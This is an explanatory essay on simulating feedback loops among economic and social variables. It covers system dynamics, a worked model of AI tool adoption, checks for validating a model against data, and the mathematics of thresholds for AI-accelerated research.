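# Simulating Feedback Loops Among Economic and Social Variables

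## Background: what it means to simulate a feedback loop

A feedback loop is a chain of influences that starts at a variable and returns to it. For example, rising house prices make banks more willing to lend, and the extra lending pushes prices up further. Similarly, investment in artificial intelligence (AI) pays for more capable systems, and the revenue from those systems attracts more investment. To simulate a feedback loop, a modeller writes a rule for how each quantity changes, sets the starting values, and has a computer apply the rules repeatedly. Researchers have simulated factories, cities, epidemics and the world economy this way since the 1950s, and more recently the development of AI.

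### Stocks, flows and loops

When someone joins a messaging service in a town of 10,000 people, the service becomes a little more useful to that person's friends. Some of the friends then join, which makes it more useful still. The number of users is a stock, a quantity that accumulates over time and has a value at every moment. The numbers of people who join and leave each month are flows, the rates at which a stock rises or falls. People often confuse the two. Even if fewer people join this month than last month, the stock keeps rising as long as more people join than leave. The foreword to *Feedback Economics* (2021), a collection edited by Cavana, Dangerfield and colleagues, repeats an old jibe, which Joan Robinson credited to her fellow economist Michał Kalecki, that economics is "the science of confusing stocks with flows".

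Auping, d'Hont and colleagues (2024), in *The Delft Method for System Dynamics*, a university textbook, write the relation as an equation:

S(t) = S(t₀) + ∫ (f − g) dt, with the integral running from t₀ to t.

Here S is the stock, f the inflow and g the outflow. The current stock equals the initial stock plus everything that has flowed in since, minus everything that has flowed out. The modeller has to supply the initial value, S(t₀), because the rules for the flows determine only how the stock changes from there.

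The users' loop is a reinforcing loop, which means it amplifies a change in either direction. If a service starts to lose users, it becomes less useful to those who remain, and more of them leave. A balancing loop counteracts a change. The standard example is a thermostat, which turns the furnace on when the house cools and off when it warms. MIT (1961) used this example in a press release to explain feedback to newspaper readers. To tell which kind of loop they have, Auping and colleagues mark each link plus if the two variables move in the same direction and minus if they move in opposite directions, then multiply the signs. The loop is reinforcing if the number of minuses is even and balancing if it is odd. If the correction in a balancing loop arrives late, the variable overshoots its target and may swing back and forth around it.

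The messaging service also has a balancing loop, because every new user leaves one fewer person to recruit. Suppose nobody leaves and the number of people who join each month is 0.5 × users × the share of the town that has not yet joined. About 50 people join in a month when there are 100 users, 1,250 when there are 5,000, and 450 when there are 9,000. The reinforcing loop dominates at first, so growth speeds up. Once half the town has joined, the balancing loop dominates and growth slows, even though the rule has not changed. Richardson, writing about early modelling practice in system dynamics, notes that only nonlinear systems can shift dominance from one loop to another by themselves. The rule here is nonlinear because it multiplies the number of users by a share that depends on the number of users.

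The 0.5 in the rule is a parameter, a number that the modeller sets and the simulation does not change. An exogenous input may vary during the run, but its path comes from outside the model, as when the modeller takes the town's population from an official projection. Jay Forrester, the engineer who founded system dynamics, allowed such inputs only where the modeller is willing to assume that nothing inside the model affects them (Forrester, 1961, *Industrial Dynamics*, chapter *Models*). In a model of a messaging service, population probably meets this condition. The number of smartphone owners may not, because some people buy a phone in order to use the service. A modeller who takes phone ownership from an outside table has then left out a feedback loop without noticing.

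### A formula and a step-by-step computation

There are two ways to calculate the future balance of a savings account. Suppose an account holds 1,000 euros and pays 5 percent interest at the end of each year, with no further deposits or withdrawals. The first way is to use the compound-interest formula, B(t) = 1,000 × 1.05ᵗ, which gives 2,653 euros for year 20. Mathematicians call this a closed-form solution, meaning a formula that gives a variable's value at any time without calculating the steps in between. The second way is to add 5 percent to the balance, record the result, and repeat. This gives 1,050.00 euros after one year, 1,102.50 after two, 1,157.63 after three, and 2,653 after twenty. The two methods agree exactly because the bank also credits interest once a year. For a process that runs continuously, the year-by-year calculation would only be an approximation.

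Now suppose the saver takes out 40 euros at the end of every year, just after the interest arrives. The balance still has a formula, B(t) = 800 + 200 × 1.05ᵗ, which gives 1,331 euros in year 20.

The trouble begins when the withdrawal becomes a second variable that depends on the first. Suppose the saver spends more freely when the account looks healthy and cuts back when it looks thin:

- next balance = 1.05 × balance − withdrawal
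- next withdrawal = withdrawal × balance ÷ 1,000

So if the balance at the start of a year is 3 percent above 1,000 euros, the following year's withdrawal is 3 percent larger than this year's. The first withdrawal is again 40 euros. A spreadsheet works through these two lines in a moment:

| Year | Balance, withdrawals fixed at 40 | Balance, withdrawals adjusting | Next withdrawal, adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|
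| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 40 |
| 5 | 1,055 | 1,051 | 44 |
| 10 | 1,126 | 1,068 | 60 |
| 15 | 1,216 | 991 | 75 |
| 20 | 1,331 | 875 | 55 |

The two savers' balances are nearly the same for five years. The second saver's balance then peaks at 1,071 euros in year 9 and falls, because by then the withdrawals exceed the interest and the saver cuts back too late to stop the decline. Interest is a reinforcing loop and the spending habit is a balancing loop with a lag, and few people would guess their combined effect from reading the two rules.

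No known formula gives the 875 directly. Mutual dependence alone does not rule out such a formula. If the saver changed the withdrawal by a fixed number of cents for every euro in the account, the two variables would still depend on each other, but a closed-form solution would exist. Such a system is linear, meaning that each term is a constant times a single variable. In a linear system the effects of separate disturbances add up, so a mathematician can build every solution from a few simple ones.

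The second saver's rule multiplies the balance by the withdrawal, so effects no longer add up. The effect of an extra 10 euros in the account on next year's withdrawal now depends on how large the withdrawal already is. We can still get a formula by substituting each year's equation into the next, but the formula grows quickly. In year 2 the expression for the balance contains a product of two starting values. By year 5 its longest product has eight factors, and by year 20 it has 10,946. Working out that formula would take far longer than calculating the twenty steps one at a time.

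Some nonlinear equations have closed-form solutions. For example, if people join the messaging service continuously rather than in monthly batches, its number of users follows the logistic curve, an S-shaped path with a well-known formula. But such solutions rarely exist once a second or third variable is added. Forrester wrote in 1961 that mathematics could solve "only the most trivial of problems" among nonlinear systems, and Auping and colleagues still say that modelling software computes sets of interlocking equations numerically because the sets are so large.

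Simulation steps through a model's equations instead of solving them, but the equations stay the same. If the two equations for the saver's account describe the saver's habit incorrectly, the simulation will still be wrong in year 20, however precisely the computer calculates the result.

However, a simulation yields only a single path, for one set of starting values and parameters, whereas the compound-interest formula shows how the balance depends on the interest rate for all rates at once. To learn what 4 percent would do to the second saver, one has to run the simulation again, and even then one can't be certain what 3 percent would do. Forrester openly accepted this limitation. He argued that once a modeller stops asking for a general solution, nonlinear systems are no harder to handle than linear ones, but the method becomes experimental and cannot guarantee an optimum. He also pointed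 out that a roomful of people could do the same work by playing the parts of the system, though the computer did it for less than a thousandth of the cost.

### Three families of models

System dynamics, the oldest tradition to build whole models around feedback loops, works with totals, such as all the users, all the inventory or all the capital. It began in the mid-1950s, when managers at General Electric could not explain why employment at their appliance plants in Kentucky rose and fell in a three-year cycle. The ordinary business cycle did not seem to account for it. Jay Forrester had designed feedback controls for guns and radar during the war, then led construction of Whirlwind I, an early digital computer, before moving to MIT's new school of management in 1956. According to the System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics*, he worked through the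 plants' hiring and layoff rules by hand, step by step, and found that they produced the swings without any outside influence. This shows that the firm's own policies were enough to cause a cycle, but it does not rule out other contributing causes.

Richard Bennett wrote the first language for such models, SIMPLE, in 1958, and Phyllis Fox and Alexander Pugh wrote its successor, DYNAMO, a year later. By the time *Industrial Dynamics* came out in 1961, MIT was advertising studies with as many as 2,000 variables, far more than a manager could relate to one another in his head. In *Fons et origo*, a history of the book and its reception, Lane (2022) traces the preference for computation over formulas to a 1956 memo in which Forrester proposed computer simulation in place of "explicit solutions". Modelers later extended the method from companies to cities and then to the whole planet, most famously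 in World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972).

In an agent-based model, the modeller gives rules to many separate people or firms, lets them interact, and adds up the results. A system dynamics model of the messaging service would hold one number for all users, whereas an agent-based model would hold 10,000 townspeople, each with particular friends. Auping and colleagues note that system dynamics is normally continuous and deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same path, while agent-based models advance in discrete time steps and involve chance. Marc Lavoie, who wrote the foreword to *Feedback Economics*, observes that both kinds of modeller tend to assume that people follow habits and rules of thumb, as the saver above does.

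The growth models of mainstream economics often assume that people plan ahead rather than follow rules of thumb. A household in such a model chooses how much to save this year by weighing what it expects to earn and consume in all later years. Rules of thumb need only present and past values, so the computer can calculate each step in order from the initial value. With planners, this year's saving depends on next year's income, which depends on this year's saving. The computer therefore has to search for an entire path on which plans and outcomes agree, typically by guessing a path, checking it and revising the guess. GATE, a model of AI investment and economic growth from the research organisation Epoch AI, is of this type. Economists also tend to count time in whole periods, whereas system dynamics treats it as continuous. In his introduction to *Feedback Economics*, Michael Radzicki suspects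 that this is simply because official statistics are published on a schedule.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A simulation run supports a conditional statement, called a scenario. If the account pays 5 percent and the saver keeps to the habit described, the balance in year 20 will be 875 euros. This remains true even if the bank cuts its rate next week, because the statement is conditional on the rate holding. Someone who forecasts 875 euros is also asserting that the rate will hold and the habit will last, and needs evidence for both. The same table of numbers can present either a scenario or a forecast, which is one reason readers so often mistake a published scenario for a prediction.

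Forrester firmly favoured scenarios. He saw "ample reason to believe" that models would not, in the foreseeable future, predict the state of an economy at a specific date, but he did not think their usefulness depended on such predictions. He thought a model should reproduce the character of the system's behaviour: whether it grows or oscillates, how far apart its peaks are, and whether it amplifies or damps outside shocks. By that standard, a model of the Kentucky plants would succeed if it produced a three-year cycle, even if it placed every peak in the wrong month. Auping and colleagues similarly treat policy tests as a way to explore possible futures rather than predict the future.

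Researchers disagreed about what a modeller may put into the "if". When nobody had measured a parameter, Forrester would estimate it, run the model, and see whether the result was sensitive to the estimate. He argued that leaving out a factor for lack of data amounts to giving it a value of zero, which is probably the one value known to be wrong. Lane quotes a 1963 review by A. Battersby, an operations researcher, who found this treatment of parameters "somewhat cavalier" and called it a "dangerous doctrine".

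Forrester's argument about omission is more convincing, since leaving a factor out means guessing that its effect is zero. But Battersby's worry is reasonable when a model contains many guesses. A parameter that has little effect while the others are fixed may matter a great deal once they change, and with enough free parameters a modeller can get a three-year cycle from the wrong equations as well as from the right ones. A scenario can also be tested against evidence. If the bank does pay 5 percent for twenty years and the saver does keep to the habit, but the account holds 1,300 euros at the end, then something is wrong with the equations.

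## Building a model step by step: capability, adoption and friction

Suppose a trade association wants to know how many of its member firms will be using a new AI tool in six years. The tool improves every year. Firms that use it pay for further improvement, and each firm that installs it makes installation a little easier for the next, because consultants gain experience and suppliers fix faults. A model of this process needs only two stocks and three equations, so a reader can work through it by hand, using the same steps that modellers use with hundreds of variables. The tool, the firms and all the numbers are fictional.

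### The question and the boundary

The modeller begins by writing down the question and the output that would answer it. Here the question is what share of firms will use the tool in year 6, and how much of that share comes from adoption getting easier as it spreads. The output is the share of firms using the tool in each year from 0 to 6. Because the second part of the question is about adoption getting easier, friction (the costs and obstacles that slow the use of a technology that already works) has to change during the run. If the association had asked only for the share, the modeller might have made friction a constant.

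Auping and colleagues tell students to model a problem rather than a whole system. They warn that an aim such as providing "an understanding of the situation" is very likely a waste of time, because it doesn't help the modeller decide what to include. They also find that clients often discover what they want to know only after seeing a prototype, so the question may change once the model runs.

It helps to sketch the expected result before writing any equations. *Systems Thinking*, a chapter in a teaching guide from James Madison University, recommends a graph with time on the horizontal axis that shows the problem's history, the future people hope for and the future they fear. In our example, the association might expect adoption to climb slowly from 10 percent, speed up, and then level off as fewer firms are left to adopt. If the simulation later produces a different curve, either the model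 contains a mistake or the association's expectation was wrong.

The modeller next sets the model's boundary by deciding which variables the model will calculate, which will come from outside, and which to leave out. Auping and colleagues give the example of a model of tourism in a region with wildlife. The modeller may omit the wildlife if it has no influence on tourism and nobody values it for its own sake, but not if tourists come to see the animals and also drive them away. Our model calculates capability, adoption and friction. Price, rival tools, regulation and the supply of computer chips stay outside. By leaving out price, we assume that it will not respond to adoption strongly enough to matter within six years. A critic could reasonably doubt that assumption, whereas one who wants employment in the model probably wants an answer to a different question.

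### The causal diagram

A causal diagram draws the plus and minus links between variables as arrows. The rules in *Systems Thinking* require each variable to have a noun for a name and to be something that can clearly increase or decrease. So "capability" works and "improving the tool" does not. The guide also tells modellers to include relevant variables that are hard to measure, which is fortunate for friction. The example has five loops:

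- Capability → (+) yearly rise in capability → (+) capability. A better tool helps its makers build the next version.
- Adoption → (+) yearly rise in capability → (+) capability → (+) yearly rise in adoption → (+) adoption. Users pay for research, and a better tool attracts more users.
- Adoption → (+) yearly rise in adoption → (+) adoption. Firms copy other firms.
- Adoption → (−) firms still without the tool → (+) yearly rise in adoption → (+) adoption. The pool of possible new users shrinks.
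- Adoption → (−) friction → (−) yearly rise in adoption → (+) adoption. Experience makes installation cheaper.

The loop through the remaining firms has one minus sign, so it is balancing. The friction loop has two, so it is reinforcing, like the other three.

The diagram doesn't show how strong each loop is, so it can't show which loop will dominate or when. Growth may not speed up indefinitely, even though there are four reinforcing loops and only one balancing loop. Zagonel and Corbet's *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling* describes a dispute in the field over whether modellers may sometimes stop at the diagram. Even Coyle, who argued that they may, accepted that nobody can reliably predict behaviour over time by looking at a diagram.

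### Stocks, flows and equations

To separate stocks from flows, Auping and colleagues suggest imagining that the whole system suddenly stops. Firms that have the tool still have it, and the tool is as capable as before, so adoption and capability are stocks. Their yearly increases stop, so those are flows. Friction would also keep its value, but it doesn't accumulate. The computer recalculates it each year from the current level of adoption, so modellers call it an auxiliary variable.

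Every loop must pass through at least one stock (or a delay, which also stores past values). Otherwise friction now would depend on adoption now, which would depend on friction now, and the computer could not calculate either one first.

The modeller then writes one equation for each flow and one for the auxiliary variable. With C for capability, a for the share of firms that have adopted, and F for friction, these are:

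- F = 1 − 0.5·a
- rise in C over the year = 0.2·C·(1 + a)
- rise in a over the year = 0.3·C·a·(1 − a)/F

Capability grows by 20 percent a year if nobody uses the tool and by 40 percent if everybody does. The term a·(1 − a) works like the rule for the messaging service, because firms without the tool learn about it from firms that have it. Higher capability speeds up adoption, and friction slows it down. When every firm has adopted the tool, friction is half what it would be with no users.

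Our equation multiplies these influences rather than adding them. Auping and colleagues point out that a multiplied effect can shut off a flow completely, which an added one generally can't. In our equation no firm adopts once a reaches 1, because 1 − a is then zero. If the modeller had instead added 0.1·C to represent the attraction of a better tool, the model would keep adding adopters after every firm had adopted.

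### Checking units and limits

The usual checks on such a model come from a list of 17 tests that Jay Forrester and Peter Senge published in 1980. John Sterman's textbook *Business Dynamics* (2000) condensed them to 12. Zagonel and Corbet, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, split the two lists into 24 questions and sorted them by the kind of modelling they suit. They cite Wakeland and Hoarfrost, who tried to compare the tests' benefits with the effort required and found that checks of structure, units and boundary gave more benefit for the effort than sensitivity analysis did. Wakeland and Hoarfrost acknowledged that their measures were somewhat subjective, but it makes sense to start with checks that take a few minutes.

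*Units.* A flow must have the unit of its stock divided by time. Adoption is a share and capability is an index that equals 1 in year 0, so both are pure numbers, and the coefficients 0.2 and 0.3 must be rates per year. If the modeller measured capability with a test on which the tool scored 50 in year 0, the coefficient 0.3 would have to become 0.006. Software can check units automatically, but Auping and colleagues warn that a modeller can defeat the check by multiplying by a constant of 1 that carries the missing unit. *Introduction to System Dynamics Modeling*, another chapter of the James Madison guide, forbids constants added only to make the units correct. Our example passes the check, but this is weak evidence that its equations are right, because the check can catch few errors in a model made mostly of pure numbers.

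*Conservation.* Quantities in the model should not appear from nowhere or vanish. Each firm that adopts leaves the group of non-adopters, so the two groups' shares always add up to 1. The example does not track money this way. Users' payments speed up research, but no stock of money shrinks when they pay. This would be a serious gap if the association had asked about its members' profits.

In an extreme-values test, the modeller puts an extreme value into each equation and checks whether the result is plausible. With a at 1, no more firms adopt, which is right because they all have the tool already. With a at 0, no firm ever adopts, because firms adopt only by copying others, so the model can't describe the launch of a tool. With C at 0, adoption stops rising, but the 10 percent of firms that already have the tool keep using it even though it can no longer do anything. This happens because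 the equations have no outflow for firms that give the tool up.

Auping and colleagues argue that the case of zero capability matters even if it never occurs, because the way a relationship bends as it approaches an extreme can also affect its ordinary range. Here the missing outflow probably does little harm while the tool keeps improving, but it would matter if a rival tool overtook it, since real firms would switch. The modeller should either add an outflow or state that the model applies only to a tool that has some users and keeps improving.

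### Parameters and starting values

*Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models* (Sterman, 1983) recommends estimating parameters from data "below the level of aggregation" of the model, such as interviews, surveys and engineering records. In our example, the modeller should estimate the 0.3 by finding out how individual firms came to adopt the tool, instead of adjusting it until the model's adoption curve matches the historical one. The modeller should keep the historical curve to test the model.

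| Number | Meaning | Where a modeller could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Share of firms using the tool in year 0 | Survey of firms, or the supplier's usage data |
| 0.2 | Yearly growth of capability with no users | Successive versions of the tool tried on the same tasks |
| 1, the unwritten coefficient of a in (1 + a) | How much full adoption adds to that growth, relative to growth with no users | Suppliers' research budgets, plus expert estimates of what the research yields |
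| 0.3 | Speed at which adoption spreads at starting capability and full friction | Surveys asking firms when they adopted and why; dated usage data |
| 0.5 | Fall in friction between no adoption and full adoption | Cost and duration of installation in industries with few users and with many |

The starting capability of 1 doesn't need to be measured, because it only defines the index. The unwritten coefficient of 1 on *a* is easy to overlook, but it is probably the hardest number to measure, because nobody can observe how fast the tool would have improved without customers.

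Even the starting share depends on what counts as use. A survey may count a firm as a user after one employee has tried the tool, while usage data might show that only a few firms use it every week. If the modeller takes the 0.1 from a survey and the 0.3 from usage data, the two numbers may rest on different definitions of use.

In *Reflections on System Dynamics in 2025*, Morecroft (2025) considers experienced people's knowledge a vital source because it covers procedures and priorities that written and numerical records rarely contain. But he finds that their expectations about how a system will behave are often misleading, since people cannot reliably work out the effects of feedback loops. By this reasoning, the modeller should ask a purchasing manager how long the last three software approvals took, but should not rely on the manager's guess about adoption in year 6.

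A small error in a parameter can greatly change a model's results, as a textbook exercise by Auping and colleagues shows. A region has 100 muskrats, and each adds 20 muskrats a year. Trappers set 100 traps, and each trap catches an average fraction of 0.2 of the population per year. Births and catches then cancel out, and the population stays at 100. With continuous growth, a fraction of 0.195 gives about 14,800 muskrats after ten years, while 0.205 gives fewer than one. No field biologist could measure the catch rate accurately enough to predict which will happen. Our model is much less sensitive to its parameters over six years, but one can't know that before running it.

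### Running the model

In year 0, friction is 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. Capability rises by 0.2 × 1 × 1.1 = 0.22, and adoption by 0.3 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.9/0.95 = 0.028. The computer has to calculate both rises from the old values before it updates either stock. If it used the new capability of 1.22 to calculate adoption, the share in year 1 would be 0.135 instead of 0.128, and the result would depend on the order of the lines in the program.

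| Year | Capability | Adoption | Friction | Rise in capability over the next year | Rise in adoption over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.950 | 0.220 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 0.128 | 0.936 | 0.275 | 0.044 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.172 | 0.914 | 0.351 | 0.070 |
| 3 | 1.85 | 0.242 | 0.879 | 0.459 | 0.116 |
| 4 | 2.30 | 0.358 | 0.821 | 0.626 | 0.193 |
| 5 | 2.93 | 0.551 | 0.724 | 0.909 | 0.300 |
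| 6 | 3.84 | 0.851 | 0.574 | | |

Adoption takes three years to go from 10 to 24 percent and three more to reach 85 percent. (The table has to stop there, because another yearly step would put adoption at 111 percent, a fault of the long time step.)

A modeller should be able to explain such a curve in words. Morecroft praises a 1975 paper on oscillations for doing this with a population of rabbits in a closed field. The paper shows that the population can't overshoot its limit if the number of rabbits is the only stock, although many people would say that "delays" or "inertia" might make it do so. Once births equal deaths, the population stops changing, and nothing else in the model can make them unequal again.

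We can explain the adoption curve in a similar way. Adoption rises 10.6 times as much in the last year as in the first, which is the product of three factors. Capability is 2.9 times as high, the term a·(1 − a), which reflects contact between users and non-users, is 2.7 times as large, and lower friction contributes a factor of 1.3. Friction therefore seems to be the least important of the three influences, but this calculation takes the level of adoption in year 5 as given, and lower friction helped bring adoption to that level.

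### Cutting one loop at a time

To find out what a loop contributes, the modeller breaks it and runs the model again. Mass and Senge argue in *Alternative Tests for the Selection of Model Variables* that such tests of a variable's effect on the whole model's behaviour are a better guide to whether it belongs in the model than a statistical test on a single equation. Modellers build in a switch to break the loop. If the friction equation is F = 1 − 0.5 × switch × a, setting the switch to 0 holds friction at 1.

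| Run | Capability in year 6 | Adoption in year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.84 | 0.85 |
| Friction held at 1 | 3.77 | 0.70 |
| Capability held at 1, friction still falling | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Both held at 1 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

If we hold capability and friction constant, adoption still rises from 10 to 37 percent because firms copy one another. Letting only friction change adds 4 percentage points to that final level, and letting only capability change adds 33. The full model, in which both change, adds 48 points, 11 more than the sum of the separate gains.

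The extra 11 points arise because the two influences reinforce each other. Friction falls only as adoption rises. With capability fixed at 1, adoption is still low in year 5 and friction has fallen only to 0.83. In the full model, rising capability has pushed adoption past one half by year 5, and friction has fallen to 0.72. The equation also multiplies the two effects, so lower friction adds more to the yearly rise in adoption when capability is higher. More firms therefore adopt early, and others copy them in later years.

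Friction therefore has no single contribution. It is worth 4 points if we add it while capability is constant, and 15 points if we remove it from the full model. We could average the two orders, which would credit friction with about 10 points and capability with about 38. These add up to 48, but only because we chose to split the extra 11 points equally. The share of a result that a particular loop "accounts for" depends on which other loops are running.

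More seriously, a cut may remove more than the modeller intended. Holding capability at 1 breaks the loop in which users pay for research, but it also removes the improvement that would have happened anyway. To cut only the loop, the modeller can let capability keep growing and fix adoption at 0.1 in the capability equation alone. Capability then grows by 22 percent a year and reaches 3.30, and adoption still reaches 82 percent. So the feedback from adoption to capability adds only about 3 points to adoption by year 6, compared with the 44 estimated by holding capability at 1. Most of the extra capability arrives too late to affect adoption within six years.

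The value at which we freeze a variable also affects the result. Friction starts at 0.95, and freezing it there gives 74 percent adoption in year 6, compared with 70 percent when we freeze it at 1.

### Choices hidden in the equations

Each equation contains decisions that a reader of the results would not see. One is that friction depends on the level of adoption. This makes sense if friction is mainly inexperience, since the consultants keep their experience even if no new firm adopts for a year. But if the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can install the tool, friction depends on how fast firms have been adopting it. Friction then rises when too many firms want the tool at once, which makes the friction loop a balancing loop.

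If we replace the friction equation with F = 0.95 + 2 × (rise in adoption over the previous year) and start from a year with no rise, adoption reaches 63 percent in year 6 instead of 85. But in year 3 it is 23 percent instead of 24, a difference few surveys could detect. After three years of data, the association could not tell from the adoption curve which equation was right. It would do better to compare two industries that reached the same level of adoption at different speeds. If installation costs more in the industry that adopted faster, friction probably depends on speed.

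The modeller must also decide what limits growth. The factor 1 − a limits adoption, but nothing limits capability. Once every firm uses the tool, capability grows by 40 percent a year indefinitely, or almost 29-fold in a decade. A modeller who thinks that data, electricity or research ideas will run short could multiply the rise in capability by 1 − C/5, which sets a ceiling of 5. Capability then reaches only 2.56 in year 6 and adoption only 70 percent, about the same loss as from holding friction at 1. The ceiling therefore matters long before capability gets near it. In the first years its effect looks much like that of a slightly lower growth rate, so a modeller could not detect it from early data either.

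### Comparing the model with data

The last step is to check whether the model reproduces known history. Sterman considers this test necessary but weak. A model that fails it will rightly lose its audience, but passing proves little, because a modeller can fit any data as closely as desired. In one exercise in *Introduction to System Dynamics Modeling*, students choose birth and death rates that reproduce world population since 1950, then consider whether other rates would work equally well. Other rates would, because total population depends only on the difference between the two. Births of 3 percent with deaths of 1.3 percent give the same curve as 4 percent with 2.3.

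Auping and colleagues give no weight to a good fit from a model with more than four parameters, and even our small model has five. If the association tuned all five to seven yearly adoption figures, a close match would be almost no evidence that the equations were right. It matters that the parameters come from other data, because a mismatch with the historical curve can then prove the model wrong.

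Sterman also wanted modellers to report how large their errors were and of what kind. Many simply plotted the simulated and actual curves together and asked readers to judge whether they were close enough. He proposed splitting the mean squared error into three parts, using a method from the economist Henri Theil:

mean squared error = (S̄ − Ā)² + (s_S − s_A)² + 2(1 − r)·s_S·s_A

Here S̄ and Ā are the averages of the simulated and actual series, s_S and s_A are their standard deviations, and r is the correlation between them. The first term is large if the simulation is too high or too low on average. The second is large if the simulation swings or grows too much or too little. The third is large if the two series have similar averages and variation but don't move together from point to point.

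Sterman tried this on his own model of energy and the American economy, which starts in 1950 and has only three exogenous inputs. Simulated private investment had a root-mean-square error of 11.7 percent, and nearly 90 percent of the squared error came from the third term. This did not worry him, because actual investment had fluctuated with the business cycle, which he had deliberately left out. Energy consumption after conversion losses was off by 9.7 percent, and nearly two-thirds of that squared error came from the second term. He had assumed that the energy system was always 80 percent efficient, but its actual efficiency fell from 88 to 70 percent.

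The largest error, 14 percent, was in the real price of energy, and more than half of it was bias. The model missed much of the fall in prices between 1950 and 1970. Sterman could have tuned it, but he argued that this would add nothing to confidence in a model meant for long-term trends. He was right not to tune it, but the model was supposed to show how resource depletion and rising energy prices affect growth, so a persistent error in the price of energy seems harder to excuse than a missing business cycle. Modellers who judge errors by the model's purpose can explain away almost any error, unless they listed what the model leaves out before comparing it with the data.

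## What the mathematics shows: loop strength and thresholds

Models in which AI speeds up AI research can be as sensitive as the muskrat exercise, because they too contain two opposing forces that may almost cancel out. Better AI does more research, but further improvements get harder to find. The simplest of these models is a single equation with a closed-form solution, so one can calculate the tipping point exactly.

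### One equation and its exponent

Let A be the quantity that feeds its own growth, such as the efficiency of AI software, and let it equal 1 at the start. The equation is

dA/dt = k·A^r

The left side is the speed at which A rises. The parameter k is the growth rate at the start, and the exponent r measures how strongly the current level of A affects the speed. If r is 0, A rises by the same amount every year. If r is 1, the rise is proportional to A and growth is exponential, like continuously compounded interest. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate keeps rising too.

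To solve the equation, divide both sides by A^r and integrate. This gives (A^(1−r) − 1)/(1 − r) = kt, and rearranging gives

A = [1 + (1 − r)·k·t]^(1/(1−r))

For r = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and the solution is A = e^(kt) instead. With k = 0.5, the results are:

| r | A after 10 years | A after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 87 | 3,325 |
| 1 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 1.05 | 315 | 1,048,576 |
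| 1.1 | 1,024 | infinite |

The last entry is infinite because, when r is above 1, the expression in square brackets shrinks as time passes. It reaches zero at

t* = 1/(k(r − 1))

which is 20 years for r = 1.1. Zero raised to a negative power is infinite, and mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity. On the way there, A takes ten years to grow about a thousandfold, five years to do so again, and two and a half years to do so a third time.

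In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will become infinite this way. The date when the equation reaches infinity is useful because something the equation leaves out must take over before then. Physicists often treat singularities in their models the same way.

When r is near 1, small changes in it have a large effect on t*. With k = 0.5, the singularity comes in year 10 if r is 1.2, year 20 if r is 1.1, year 40 if r is 1.05 and year 200 if r is 1.01. If r is 0.99, it never comes. An estimate of 1.05 ± 0.06 for r would be good by the standards of economics, but researchers still couldn't tell from it whether there would be a singularity.

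Long before any singularity, an error in r also affects the result more than a similar error in k. Near r = 1, the logarithm of A is approximately kt + (r − 1)(kt)²/2. The first term is ordinary exponential growth, and the second is the effect of r, which grows with the square of time. If r is 1, raising k by 5 percent makes A 1.6 times as large after 20 years, while raising r by 5 percent makes A 48 times as large.

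### Where the exponent comes from

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the loop in words. AI systems that get better and faster at research enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces still better systems. To get an exponent out of this, economists begin with an equation for the production of ideas that Charles Jones published in 1995:

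dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology, here the amount of research work that AI software gets out of a unit of computing power.
- L is research labour.
- δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.7, doubling their number raises the output of ideas by only 62 percent.
- β, which is above 0, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

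With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so the growth rate falls. Jones attributes the steady progress of the past to population growth, which technology made possible and which increased the number of researchers.

Now suppose AI does the research. The labour available is then L = C·A, where C is the computing power devoted to research. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

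dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

This has the same form as the first equation, with k = δ·C^λ and r = 1 + λ − β. The exponent r is above 1 when λ is larger than β, that is, when the extra workforce adds more than the growing difficulty of research takes away. With λ = 0.7, r is 1.1 if β is 0.6 and 0.9 if β is 0.8.

Computing power affects k but not r. With λ at 0.7, doubling C would bring a singularity forward from year 20 to about year 12, but no fixed amount of computing power can create one if r is below 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a different kind of model and also finds that more computing power, money or staff can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. Fast progress is therefore weak evidence that a loop has crossed the threshold.

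λ and β are hard to measure separately, but the threshold depends only on whether their ratio, λ/β, exceeds 1. If A grows at a steady percentage rate, L^λ·A^(−β) must be constant, so λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. The ratio λ/β is therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. If software efficiency has grown faster than the research effort behind it, handing that research to AI should set off explosive growth. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the conventional model, but argues that limits on how much research can be done in parallel could slow that growth.

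The weakest step in the derivation is probably L = C·A. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that the equation implies enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, lead author of the first GPT paper. The paper's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the research output per unit of computing power on those tasks. Ord agrees that the equation describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, but he regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also spend its effort on becoming more intelligent. His argument works once AI can do every part of the research, but before then, extra copies don't help with a task that none of them can do.

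### Adding up several loops

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) extends the threshold to models with more than one loop. Its basic tool is the elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 percent change in an input. The exponent r is an elasticity, because raising A by 1 percent raises dA/dt by r percent.

The strength of a loop with several links is the product of the elasticities along it. If several paths lead from A back to dA/dt, their strengths add. A total above 1 means the growth rate rises as A rises, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. In the derivation from Jones, the direct path has strength 1 − β and the path through AI labour has strength 1 × λ, so the total is 1 + λ − β, as before.

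The mathematics adds numbers to the plus and minus signs of a causal diagram. A reinforcing loop can still be too weak to keep growth accelerating.

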